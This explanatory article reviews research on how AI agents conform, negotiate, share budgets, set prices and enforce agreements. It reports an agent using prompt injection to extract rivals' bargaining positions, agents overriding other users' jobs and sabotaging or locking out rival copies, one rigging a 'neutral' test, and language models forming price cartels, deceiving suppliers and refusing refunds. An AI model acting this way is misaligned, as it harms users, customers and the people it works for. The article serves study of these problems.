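
In an example from ScienceAlert, programming agents could keep using an inefficient function because it is already common in the code they share. The agents would be consistent with one another, but the project would run more slowly.

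Models can conform to a group even when its answer is wrong. Dolan describes a study in which models compared the lengths of lines, a task based on Solomon Asch's experiments with people in the 1950s. The models were always right when they answered alone, but often gave a wrong answer after reading that a group had chosen it. They conformed more when the prompt described the group as scientists or judges than when it described them as children or chatbots.

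Current models also conform, but only to some answers. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six of them, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to choose a word to complete a sentence. Each model answered the same question 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that others had all chosen the word it favoured less. The table shows how much more often the models chose that word after reading that ten others had chosen it than when they answered alone.

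| Word the others chose | Average increase, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| One the model also gave often when it filled the blank freely | 49 |
| One it never gave, with nearly the same meaning as its favourite | 30 |
| One it never gave, with a partly similar meaning | 24 |
| One it never gave, with a very different meaning | 0 |

One other participant was enough to produce a 22-point increase for the first kind of word, and going from five to ten participants changed little. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a few agents could therefore lead a model to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps. They did not test such a series, and the other participants existed only in the prompt. Agents in the larger experiment may have followed the majority so readily partly because they were choosing between two meaningless letters, which are equally plausible.

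## Agents that bargain and share budgets for different users

De Marzo and colleagues' agents had no reason to care which letter won, but agents that act for different people usually have something at stake. A buyer and a seller both want a deal, but on different terms, and researchers who share a computing budget each want their own jobs to run. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers.

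### How bargaining creates value

When two parties negotiate only over a price, every euro the buyer saves is a euro the seller loses. Both can lose if they fail to agree, but no price is better for both than another. When they negotiate over several issues, some deals are better for both than others, because each party can give way on what matters less to it. Negotiation researchers call this log-rolling.

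Suppose a landlord and a tenant have to agree on the rent and the move-in date. The landlord gets 70 points for their preferred rent and 30 for their preferred date. The tenant gets 30 points for their preferred rent and 70 for their preferred date. Both get zero if they don't reach a deal.

| Deal | Landlord | Tenant | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halfway on both issues | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Landlord's rent, tenant's date | 70 | 70 | 140 |
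| Landlord's rent, halfway on the date | 85 | 35 | 120 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting every issue evenly looks fair but wastes 40 points. To find the better trade, the parties have to learn what matters to each other, and either one can use that knowledge to exploit the other. A landlord who knows that the tenant badly needs an early date can hold out for the third deal, which gives the landlord 15 more points and the tenant 35 fewer. If both hold out, they may get nothing.

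### A competition between negotiating agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition led by MIT researchers in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so they differed only in their instructions. Entrants practised on simple sales and on a lease with several issues, then each submitted a single prompt to use for buying a chair, agreeing a lease and negotiating a job offer.

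Every agent negotiated with every other agent, in about 120,000 negotiations. The version later published in the journal *PNAS* covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan. The results below come from the earlier version.

The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertive and competitive behaviour). The table shows the predicted effect of raising one score from 0 to 100, calculated from their estimates for negotiations with several issues.

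| Outcome | With both scores at 0 | Effect of warmth | Effect of dominance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a deal | 57% | +16 percentage points | No clear effect |
| Agent's own points, all negotiations | 1,199 | +259 | No clear effect |
| Joint value, all negotiations | 2,878 | +547 | No clear effect |
| Agent's own points, if there was a deal | 1,804 | −61 | +41 |
| Joint value, if there was a deal | 4,296 | No clear effect | −11 |

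Warm agents earned more because they made more deals, although they got slightly less from each. Dominant agents got slightly more from each deal, but they slightly reduced its joint value and earned no more overall. Because deals differed little in joint value and about 31% of these negotiations ended without a deal, reaching a deal mattered far more than its terms. In negotiations over price alone, warmth also led to more deals, but neither trait had a clear effect on how much an agent got.

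These effects are weak, since the two scores together explain less than 1% of the variation in points between negotiations. Warm prompts may also have been better in other ways, because the researchers did not assign warmth at random. For example, one of the coldest prompts was just an instruction to be the worst negotiator possible.

The agent that won the most for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that got other agents to reveal their bargaining positions. It ranked in the bottom 4% for the impression it left on the other side, which hurt its overall ranking. The overall winner analysed both sides' interests before each negotiation and kept that analysis from its opponent. It reached a deal 81% of the time and did well for its user while creating value for the other side, ranking in the 99th percentile for joint value and the 93rd for its own share.

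Agents of unequal ability may divide the value of a deal less evenly. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in retail negotiations than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. An agent can also fail its own user, as when one agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone that the buyer hoped to get for $500.

People in the competition negotiated only against agents. Vaccaro and colleagues report 1,550 of these negotiations by 259 people and leave the comparison with pairs of people to future research, so their results cannot show whether two agents reach more or better deals than two people.

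### A market with 400 agents

A user's agent might have to choose among hundreds of possible partners before it can bargain with one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft, with 100 agents acting for customers and 300 for businesses. The businesses sold Mexican food in one version and contractors' services in the other.

Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music or outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. A purchase had value only if it met every requirement:

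customer's gain = value of a complete match − price,

where the value was twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $20 on average, a complete match is worth $40, and paying $18 for it leaves the customer $22 better off. Paying $15 at a restaurant without the requested live music leaves the customer $15 worse off.

How close customers came to the best outcome depended on the search tool. When agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were given the three best-matching businesses, they came very close to the highest possible total gain. Agents did worse when they had to write their own search queries and read pages of ten results. The leading commercial models still beat two simple rules: picking at random among businesses that sold the right items, and picking the cheapest of those without checking the extras.

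Customers did worse when the list of results was longer. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, their total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but that didn't improve its performance.

All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers. Bansal and colleagues think this helps explain the harm from longer lists. An agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get an unsuitable offer first. This tendency would also give businesses more reason to answer quickly than to improve what they sell.

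The customers' total gain leaves out what the businesses earn. If a customer overpays by $3, the measure counts a loss, even though the business gains the same $3 and the two together lose nothing. It also counts a loss when a customer buys a meal that doesn't meet the requirements, and in that case value really is lost. The measure therefore shows how well agents served buyers, not how well the market served everyone. Businesses might also collude to keep prices high, which would raise their earnings at the customers' expense.

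Although the market had 400 agents, each purchase involved only two, and one customer's purchase did not change the value of another's. In the terms used earlier, this was a large population of small groups. No people took part, and Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with rules that a computer could calculate.

### One agent for everyone or one for each user

Users who share a resource could all use one agent, or each could have their own. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios, with up to five models. Two of the authors did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic.

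The scenarios cover four tasks. In the first, agents for 4 to 16 researchers run overnight jobs on a shared computing budget that cannot cover every job. In the second, four programmers each want a fix added to shared code before a release deadline. In the third, 17 to 52 agents act for individual patients at a fully booked clinic. To book an urgent patient, an agent has to move another patient's routine appointment to a new time. In the fourth, personal assistants for 4 to 16 people arrange a shared meal or trip, and one person makes a special request, such as ordering only a side dish.

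The table gives results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could message each other. The figures for the computing budget and the code release are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the share of cases in which the urgent patient got a timely appointment and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Task | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
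| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the personal-assistant task, a single agent honoured the special request about twice as often as a team did.

The computing budget is the closest of the four to a social dilemma. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens, the units of text AI companies use to measure usage, but the budget was 100 million. If every job got the same share of what it needed, about 35%, many would finish little or nothing. The group does best if it completes the most valuable jobs and drops the others, so some agents have to give up work that their users asked for.

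Teams that could not exchange messages did worst here, reaching 7% of the best achievable value for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar failure. Agents managing jobs on a system with limited capacity had no other way to coordinate, so they sent it far too many requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

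Letting agents send messages did not always help. At the clinic, where agents could read and add to shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without messaging and 69.5% with it.

### What happened in larger teams

In the computing task, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16 with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, a team of 16 Sonnet agents had fewer active members than a team of four. Larger teams also scored lower, which Paliskara and colleagues linked to agents that never acted or started late, and especially to spending on jobs that never finished. The scenarios differed by team size, so size may not explain the whole decline.

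Agents running on the GPT models and on Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without the other agents' agreement between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A run can therefore score well even though some agents overrode other users' wishes. Sonnet 5 judged whether the other agents had agreed, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human judgements.

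### Which remedies worked

A leader helped with the computing budget. The researchers added an agent that had no jobs of its own and told it to get as much value as possible for the group. Claude teams of every size did better with a leader. When the researchers also told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent, but teams of 16 did not.

For the code release, the agents mainly needed to know which fixes mattered most. With both models, teams reached 97% of the best achievable value when they knew the release manager's order of priority and had a leader who dropped the last fix. Opus 5 teams that knew the order did about as well without a leader.

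At the clinic, agents were reluctant to move routine appointments. Sonnet 5 often offered urgent patients an alternative, such as a place on a waiting list, and Opus 5 often booked them for a later day. In scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed, so lack of information does not explain most of Opus 5's failures.

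Three instructions raised the teams' success rates to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. The instructions were to book an urgent patient the same day, act on information from someone else, and make the booking before ending the call. These rates are higher than the single agent's, but only the teams received the instructions.

The personal assistants often placed an order before reading their messages. Depending on the model, the special request had reached the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but the agent had read it in only 47% to 67%. The researchers repeated runs in which Claude teams had failed, with different changes. The table shows how often the teams honoured the request in these repeated runs.

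| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a leader can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Agents must read their messages before ordering | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on each item and confirmation from its owner | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Having a leader made almost no difference here, because the leader could also order too early, before reading all its messages. In at least 65% of team runs with each model, at least one agent also made a change that went against the special request. The researchers could not tell whether these changes caused the failures.

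A single agent receives every request itself, which is an advantage no team starts with. Anthropic measured this advantage in another task, in which groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong option, and facts that only one agent knew pointed to the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on other Claude models did worse than chance, at 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

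In the experiments in *Worse Together*, separate agents usually did worse than one shared agent. No people took part, so the experiments don't show whether 16 researchers dividing the same computing budget would have done better or worse than either. Users who compete with one another may also be unable to share an agent, because they would have to trust it with their plans.

### Agents with tasks that conflict

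In Anthropic's most direct test of conflicting goals, three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Only one version could run at a time, and the agents did not know about each other at first. Anthropic ran this task 120 times with each of several Claude models, and each run lasted four hours.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work and protected their own. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent shutting the others out or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, with all three agents agreeing on how to resolve the conflict. In many of these runs, agents apologised, undid the damage and asked a person to decide.

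The 98% figure describes how the runs ended. Some of those runs were hostile earlier, including some in which a Mythos 5 agent locked the others out and later restored their access. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can use force more quickly.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. In one of them, the agent using Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. The agents had committed to accepting the result, so Rust's win ended the conflict, but the other two agents gave up the tasks their users had set. In other runs, the agents left the decision to a person with the authority to make it.

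Anthropic did not give this task to people, so there is no human truce rate to compare with the 98%. The cause of the truces is also unclear. A LessWrong post on the same research, also titled *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, raises the possibility that Anthropic trained Mythos 5 to cooperate. All three agents in each run were copies of the same model, so the results don't show whether Mythos 5 could reach a truce with an Opus 4.6 agent that kept escalating.

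## Pricing agents whose cooperation costs the buyer

When agents run competing shops, cooperating means that they stop undercutting each other. The sellers earn more because their customers pay higher prices. The measures in the earlier sections would mostly count this as a success, because they add up only the players' payoffs, which leaves out the customers.

### A market in which cooperation raises prices

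Suppose two sellers offer the same drink, which costs each of them €2. Buyers choose the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. In total, they buy 100 drinks a day, minus 10 for every euro of the price. Sellers set prices in whole euros. In the table, the buyers' gain is what the drinks are worth to them minus what they pay.

| Price both charge | Drinks sold | Each seller's profit | Profit from undercutting by €1 | Buyers' gain | Total for everyone |
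| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €3 | 70 | €35 | €0 | €245 | €315 |
| €4 | 60 | €60 | €70 | €180 | €300 |
| €5 | 50 | €75 | €120 | €125 | €275 |
| €6 | 40 | €80 | €150 | €80 | €240 |

The sellers face a social dilemma. They earn the most together if both charge €6, but either could then drop to €5, take all the customers and earn €150 instead of €80. Undercutting also raises a seller's profit when both charge €5 or €4. At €3, a further cut would leave no profit, so €3 each is an equilibrium.

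If the pricing agents cooperate to hold the price at €6 instead of €3, their combined profit rises by €90 and buyers lose €165. Nobody receives the other €75, because customers no longer buy 30 drinks that were worth more to them than the €2 each cost to supply.

A price of €6 is a win-win outcome among the sellers, with a welfare efficiency of 1, but it has the lowest total in the table once the buyers are included. A gentler agreement would not fix this, because the market can produce at most €320, when the price equals the cost, and competition at €3 already produces €315. At least €85 of the sellers' €90 therefore has to come from the buyers.

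High prices are harder to sustain with more sellers. A seller that undercuts the others takes the whole market and earns €150 however many rivals it has, but its share of the profit from cooperating shrinks as rivals are added. The table shows how much sellers must care about the next round (δ, as in the second section) for high prices to last, if undercutting starts a permanent price war at €3. The last column gives the shortest temporary price war that would deter undercutting when δ is 0.95.

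| Sellers | Each seller's profit at €6 | Required δ | Price war needed at δ = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | €80 | 0.61 | 2 rounds |
| 3 | €53 | 0.76 | 4 rounds |
| 4 | €40 | 0.83 | 6 rounds |
| 10 | €16 | 0.94 | 30 rounds |
| 100 | €1.60 | 0.99 | No length is enough |

The required δ approaches 1 here, whereas it never rose above 1 / *k* in the public goods game with a fixed multiplier. A thousand sellers would therefore struggle to keep prices high even if none made a mistake.

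### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pairs of Q-learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The sellers' products differed, so a seller that charged less won only some of its rival's customers. Each algorithm chose among 15 prices, with access to both sellers' prices from the previous period. The algorithms could not send messages, and they were given no instructions to collude and no information about the market.

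The researchers measured collusion by

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

where monopoly profit is what each seller would earn if they maximised their combined profit. The result is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Two sellers charging €5 in the drinks market would score (75 − 35) / (80 − 35) = 0.89.

The algorithms scored between 0.70 and 0.90. Their prices were almost always above the competitive level, but rarely as high as a monopolist's.

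High prices alone do not prove collusion, since an algorithm may have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues raise this doubt about a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning sellers kept prices up even when they had no memory and so could not punish a rival for cutting prices. In their own market, removing the memory left only a small profit gain. Making the algorithms more short-sighted, by lowering the discount factor δ from 0.95 to 0.35, cut the profit gain from over 80% to 16%, and up to 12 of those 16 points could come from rounding prices to the 15 available levels.

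When one seller cut its price, the other responded with lower prices for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to the old level. In the most closely examined setting, about half the pairs ended in an equilibrium, and the algorithms on average gave up only 0.2% of the payoff they could have had.

Calvano and colleagues found less collusion as they added sellers, but still a substantial amount with three or four. Much larger markets would be difficult to test this way because each algorithm keeps a separate estimate for every price it could charge after every combination of previous prices. That makes 3,375 estimates with two sellers, 759,375 with four and about 8.6 trillion with ten.

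### How people compare

Human sellers in laboratory markets also collude less as their number grows, and they seem to stop at smaller numbers than pricing agents do. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran their own with two to five sellers, who set quantities instead of prices. Producing less raises the price, so it serves the same purpose as refusing to undercut. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites several other studies with mostly similar results, including one in which people who could not communicate colluded more as the number of sellers fell from six to four and from four to two.

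These experiments use different markets from Calvano and colleagues', so the comparison is rough at best. Werner (2025) compared people and self-learning algorithms directly by having them set prices in the same market, with two or three sellers and varying numbers of algorithms. Normann and Sternberg (2021) compared groups of people with groups in which one seller had delegated its decisions to an algorithm.

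| Sellers | People only, in Huck and colleagues' experiments | Markets with algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Some collusion | Werner: prices stay level or rise with each algorithm added |
| 3 | Usually about the competitive equilibrium | Werner: less competition if most sellers use an algorithm and the people are inexperienced. Normann and Sternberg: more collusion with one algorithm than with none |
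| 4 | Never collusive | Normann and Sternberg: one algorithm makes no significant difference. Calvano and colleagues: algorithms alone still collude substantially |
| 5 | Never collusive | – |

*Pricing algorithms in hybrid competition between human actors and algorithms*, a summary from DICE, the Düsseldorf institute where some of this research took place, states that two competing algorithms always set higher prices than people do. The evidence that algorithms cooperate better than people is therefore fairly strong for pairs. With three sellers, the result depends on who else is in the market. With four, the claim rests on comparing simulated sellers that set prices with people who chose quantities, and a single algorithm among four sellers made little difference.

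None of these experiments had anywhere near dozens of sellers, let alone thousands. Bansal and colleagues' simulated market had 300 businesses, but no human sellers to compare them with.

Practice may explain part of the difference between people and algorithms. Friedman and colleagues reported in 2015 that people in markets with two or three sellers competed hard for the first 25 to 50 periods, but slowly moved towards collusion when the game lasted 1,200 periods. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms had hundreds of thousands of periods with the same rival. Werner's result for three sellers also depends on the people being new to the market. People with as much practice as the algorithms might collude more than the table suggests.

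An algorithm that raises everyone's prices does not necessarily help the firm that uses it. In Normann and Sternberg's experiment, firms with an algorithm earned significantly less than their rivals, probably because the rivals could charge slightly less while the algorithm kept its price high. If firms copied whichever competitor earned most, as users did in the simulations with hundreds of agents, they would drop such an algorithm, and their customers would benefit.

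People may also let an algorithm guide their prices but make the final decision themselves. In a laboratory experiment in *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion* (Hunold and Werner, 2025), algorithms recommended collusive strategies, and sellers took the recommendations into account when setting their prices.

### Whether the learning is too slow to matter

Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed about 850,000 periods to settle at typical settings, and several million when they experimented a lot. A shop would need more than 2,300 years to get through 850,000 periods if it changed its prices once a day, and still over a year and a half if it changed them every minute. During that time, the algorithms would often charge unprofitable prices.

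Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open issue, but they note that prices begin to rise well before the learning ends. A firm could also train an algorithm in simulation before using it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment that offered people an algorithm trained this way. The algorithm charges the monopoly price when it competes against a copy of itself, and rivals cannot profit by exploiting it.

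The result did not depend on one particular choice of settings. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of how fast the algorithms learned and how quickly they stopped experimenting, and the range of 0.70 to 0.90 covers all of them. Collusion also persisted when the sellers differed in costs and demand.

However, the two algorithms in each pair had learned together. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, only about 28% of pairs settled on one constant price for both sellers. The rest ended with unequal prices, repeating cycles or both. Algorithms that two firms trained separately might therefore have learned incompatible pricing strategies. S# similarly had an advantage when it played a copy of itself.

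A language model can set prices from written instructions without long training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), tested such agents and found that they quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless differences in the wording of the prompt affected how far prices rose above that level. A firm that tried several prompts and kept the most profitable could therefore end up with a collusive agent without asking for one. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that these models can work in many markets, which makes them plausible candidates for real use.

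Tacit collusion of this kind is a problem for regulators. Competition law typically targets explicit agreements, and algorithms that never communicate don't make any.

### Three language models with vending machines

Language models that can write to each other do make explicit agreements. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and tries to end with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models compete at the same location. In July 2026, the contestants were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They knew their rivals were AI systems but not which ones, according to the business site Inc. Russia.

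All three agents paid $1.50 for a bottle of water. According to Reece (2026), citing a TechCrunch report, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of its 65-cent margin to win their customers. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the $2.14 price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement. The management accepted complaints throughout the contest but never acted on any.

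Customers saved only one cent when the sellers broke their agreement. Prices can stay well above cost even when the members of a cartel break their agreement.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that across all the games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. A model that makes more agreements has more to break, and Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six games, so these counts should not be read as rates. Opus 5 noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later returned to proposing price floors and dividing up the products. It also offered its rivals wholesale discounts if they charged retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused.

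Inc. Russia also reports that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that the researchers considered the results individual observations, too few to compare the models firmly. No people ran competing machines. The contest does show that current models can propose a cartel without prompting, and that GPT-5.6 Sol could recognize that betraying one would be profitable.

The tendency to collude has gone up and down between model versions. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors did. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, also from Andon Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs in the company's other business simulations.

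In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four Arena games without colluding. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times. Some of its improvement over Opus 5 may come from playing against different rivals.

No cartel harmed buyers in those games, but all three models deceived their suppliers. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than Opus had actually paid. It also refused refunds to customers.

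## Reputation, punishment and contracts among AI agents

The agents in the vending contest agreed on prices and then undercut each other, and the simulated management did nothing about it. Groups of people that cooperate for a long time usually have some way to enforce their agreements. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied such groups in *Governing the Commons* (1990), including Swiss villagers who shared mountain pastures and Spanish farmers who shared irrigation canals. Each resource she studied supported 50 to 15,000 people. In the arrangements that lasted, users knew who had a right to the resource and helped make the rules. Monitors answered to the users, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offences.

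Penalties can increase cooperation even among strangers. In an experiment that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002, people played a public goods game in groups of four and never met the same person twice. When they could pay one unit to take three from another member, many punished low contributors, and contributions rose from round to round. Without that option, contributions fell. The punishers could not profit from the better behaviour, which benefited only others.

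Researchers have since given language models similar tools.

### Reputation in the donor game

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether language models could use reputation. The models they tested are now at least two generations out of date. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds in changing pairs. In each pair, a donor chose how much to give, and the recipient received twice that amount. Agents alternated between the two roles. Their goal, set in the prompt, was to finish with as many units as possible.

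Everyone finishes with 10 units if nobody gives, while the average is 30,720 if every donor gives everything. Because the gains compound, the average is only about 394 if every donor always gives half.

Before deciding, a donor saw what share of its units the recipient had given away in the previous round. It also saw what the agent that received that gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. The extra steps help a donor tell whether a small gift was meant to punish an agent that had given little.

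After each game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own versions, and this continued for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes ran the whole process five times for each of three models, with all 12 agents using the same model. With 12 agents and 12 rounds, each agent has only 11 possible partners, so repeat meetings were unavoidable, although Vallinder and Hughes state that there were none. Some agents may therefore have been able to return a favour directly, although the prompt did not list the donor's past partners.

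Only the Claude 3.5 Sonnet societies grew richer on average, doing so in three of the five runs. Several Gemini 1.5 Flash societies improved for a while and then collapsed. All five GPT-4o societies declined slightly from a low starting point. The first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful Claude runs, and 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs to start above some threshold of giving to succeed, but five runs are only weak evidence for this.

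The researchers also compared the best run of each model to see why Claude did better. Claude's first generation was more generous than GPT-4o's but not much more than Gemini's, so initial generosity explains only part of the gap. Claude's strategies seemed slightly better at making generous agents richer than stingy ones. New Claude agents also tended to give more than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents tended to give less. If that pattern holds generally, Claude societies may have improved partly because new agents tended to be generous whatever strategies had succeeded before. The researchers did not test this separately.

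The reputation record did matter. When donors saw only one step instead of three, Claude's improvement was smaller and Gemini's disappeared.

### Paying to punish

In a second version of the game, Vallinder and Hughes let donors spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. The table shows how often each model did so.

| Model | Meetings with punishment | Effect on average final resources |
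| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Somewhat higher |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Much lower |

Claude agents punished in about one meeting in 1,700. The threat of punishment may have been enough to keep others generous, but results varied so much between runs that the improvement could be partly luck. Gemini agents punished so often that they destroyed more than they gained.

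Punishment probably also explains o3-mini's losses in the seven-player public goods game, and human groups can waste money on it too. A punishment option can raise welfare only if agents use it rarely and against the right targets. Among these models, only Claude came close to doing that.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts compared

While the donor game tested one mechanism among copies of one model, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms among different models. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which was run both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Every model was told to maximise its own points.

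The models played four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game with *k* = 1.5, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. Both do well at $5, but each gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest money with a second player, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds.

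With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's recent games. A fuller version also showed the games of that partner's earlier partners.

Players can delegate their moves to a mediator, a third party that follows a plan everyone can read in advance. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets nothing. The mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone. A player whose partner delegates then gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 by moving for itself. If the partner does not delegate, delegating pays the same as defecting, so delegating is never worse than moving for oneself.

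A contract changes the payoffs instead. If both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 2 points, each player ends up with 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other does. Each model proposed its own mediator or contract, and the players voted on which to use.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, provided that reputation uses the fuller record. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on how the models play. The table shows average payoffs, not cooperation rates, on a scale where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

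| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own games | 32% | Not tested |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | Not tested |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned step by step. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its money about 80% of the time. In earlier experiments, models that did not reason at length were much more generous. The instruction to maximise points probably explains part of the difference, since a similar instruction made Claude Haiku 4.5 contribute almost nothing when there was no risk of catastrophe.

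Contracts worked best when the models were equally common, partly because one good proposal was enough for everyone. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. The benefits were unevenly divided. Gemini without reasoning averaged 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 56%. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to use a mediator even when delegating was in their interest.

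Reputation was much less effective than the donor game results might suggest. Models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, so they gained little from a good record. Giving models more information about their partner's earlier partners also lowered payoffs, though it had helped in the donor game. The two studies used different models, games and mixtures of partners, and only the donor game let agents learn from successful predecessors. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

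### What selection does when a mechanism is in place

Tewolde and colleagues used the payoffs to simulate a population in which models that earn more become more common. Without a mechanism, the more cooperative models disappeared and payoffs fell further. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the models that defected or failed to use the mechanism well disappeared, and payoffs rose to nearly the maximum. They could not run this simulation for reputation because partners in those games changed from round to round.

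Willis and colleagues' simulations also used repeated games, but the same kind of pressure left groups of 64 with almost no cooperation. CoopEval's games had only two or three players, so its results don't show that repetition would still achieve 99% in a group of 64.

The mediators and contracts also relied on enforcement that users might lack outside an experiment. The software carried out every mediator's plan exactly and transferred every payment a contract required. Elsewhere, an agent would need a court, a payment system or some other authority to do this, and a way to prove what the other side had done.

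### Competition between teams

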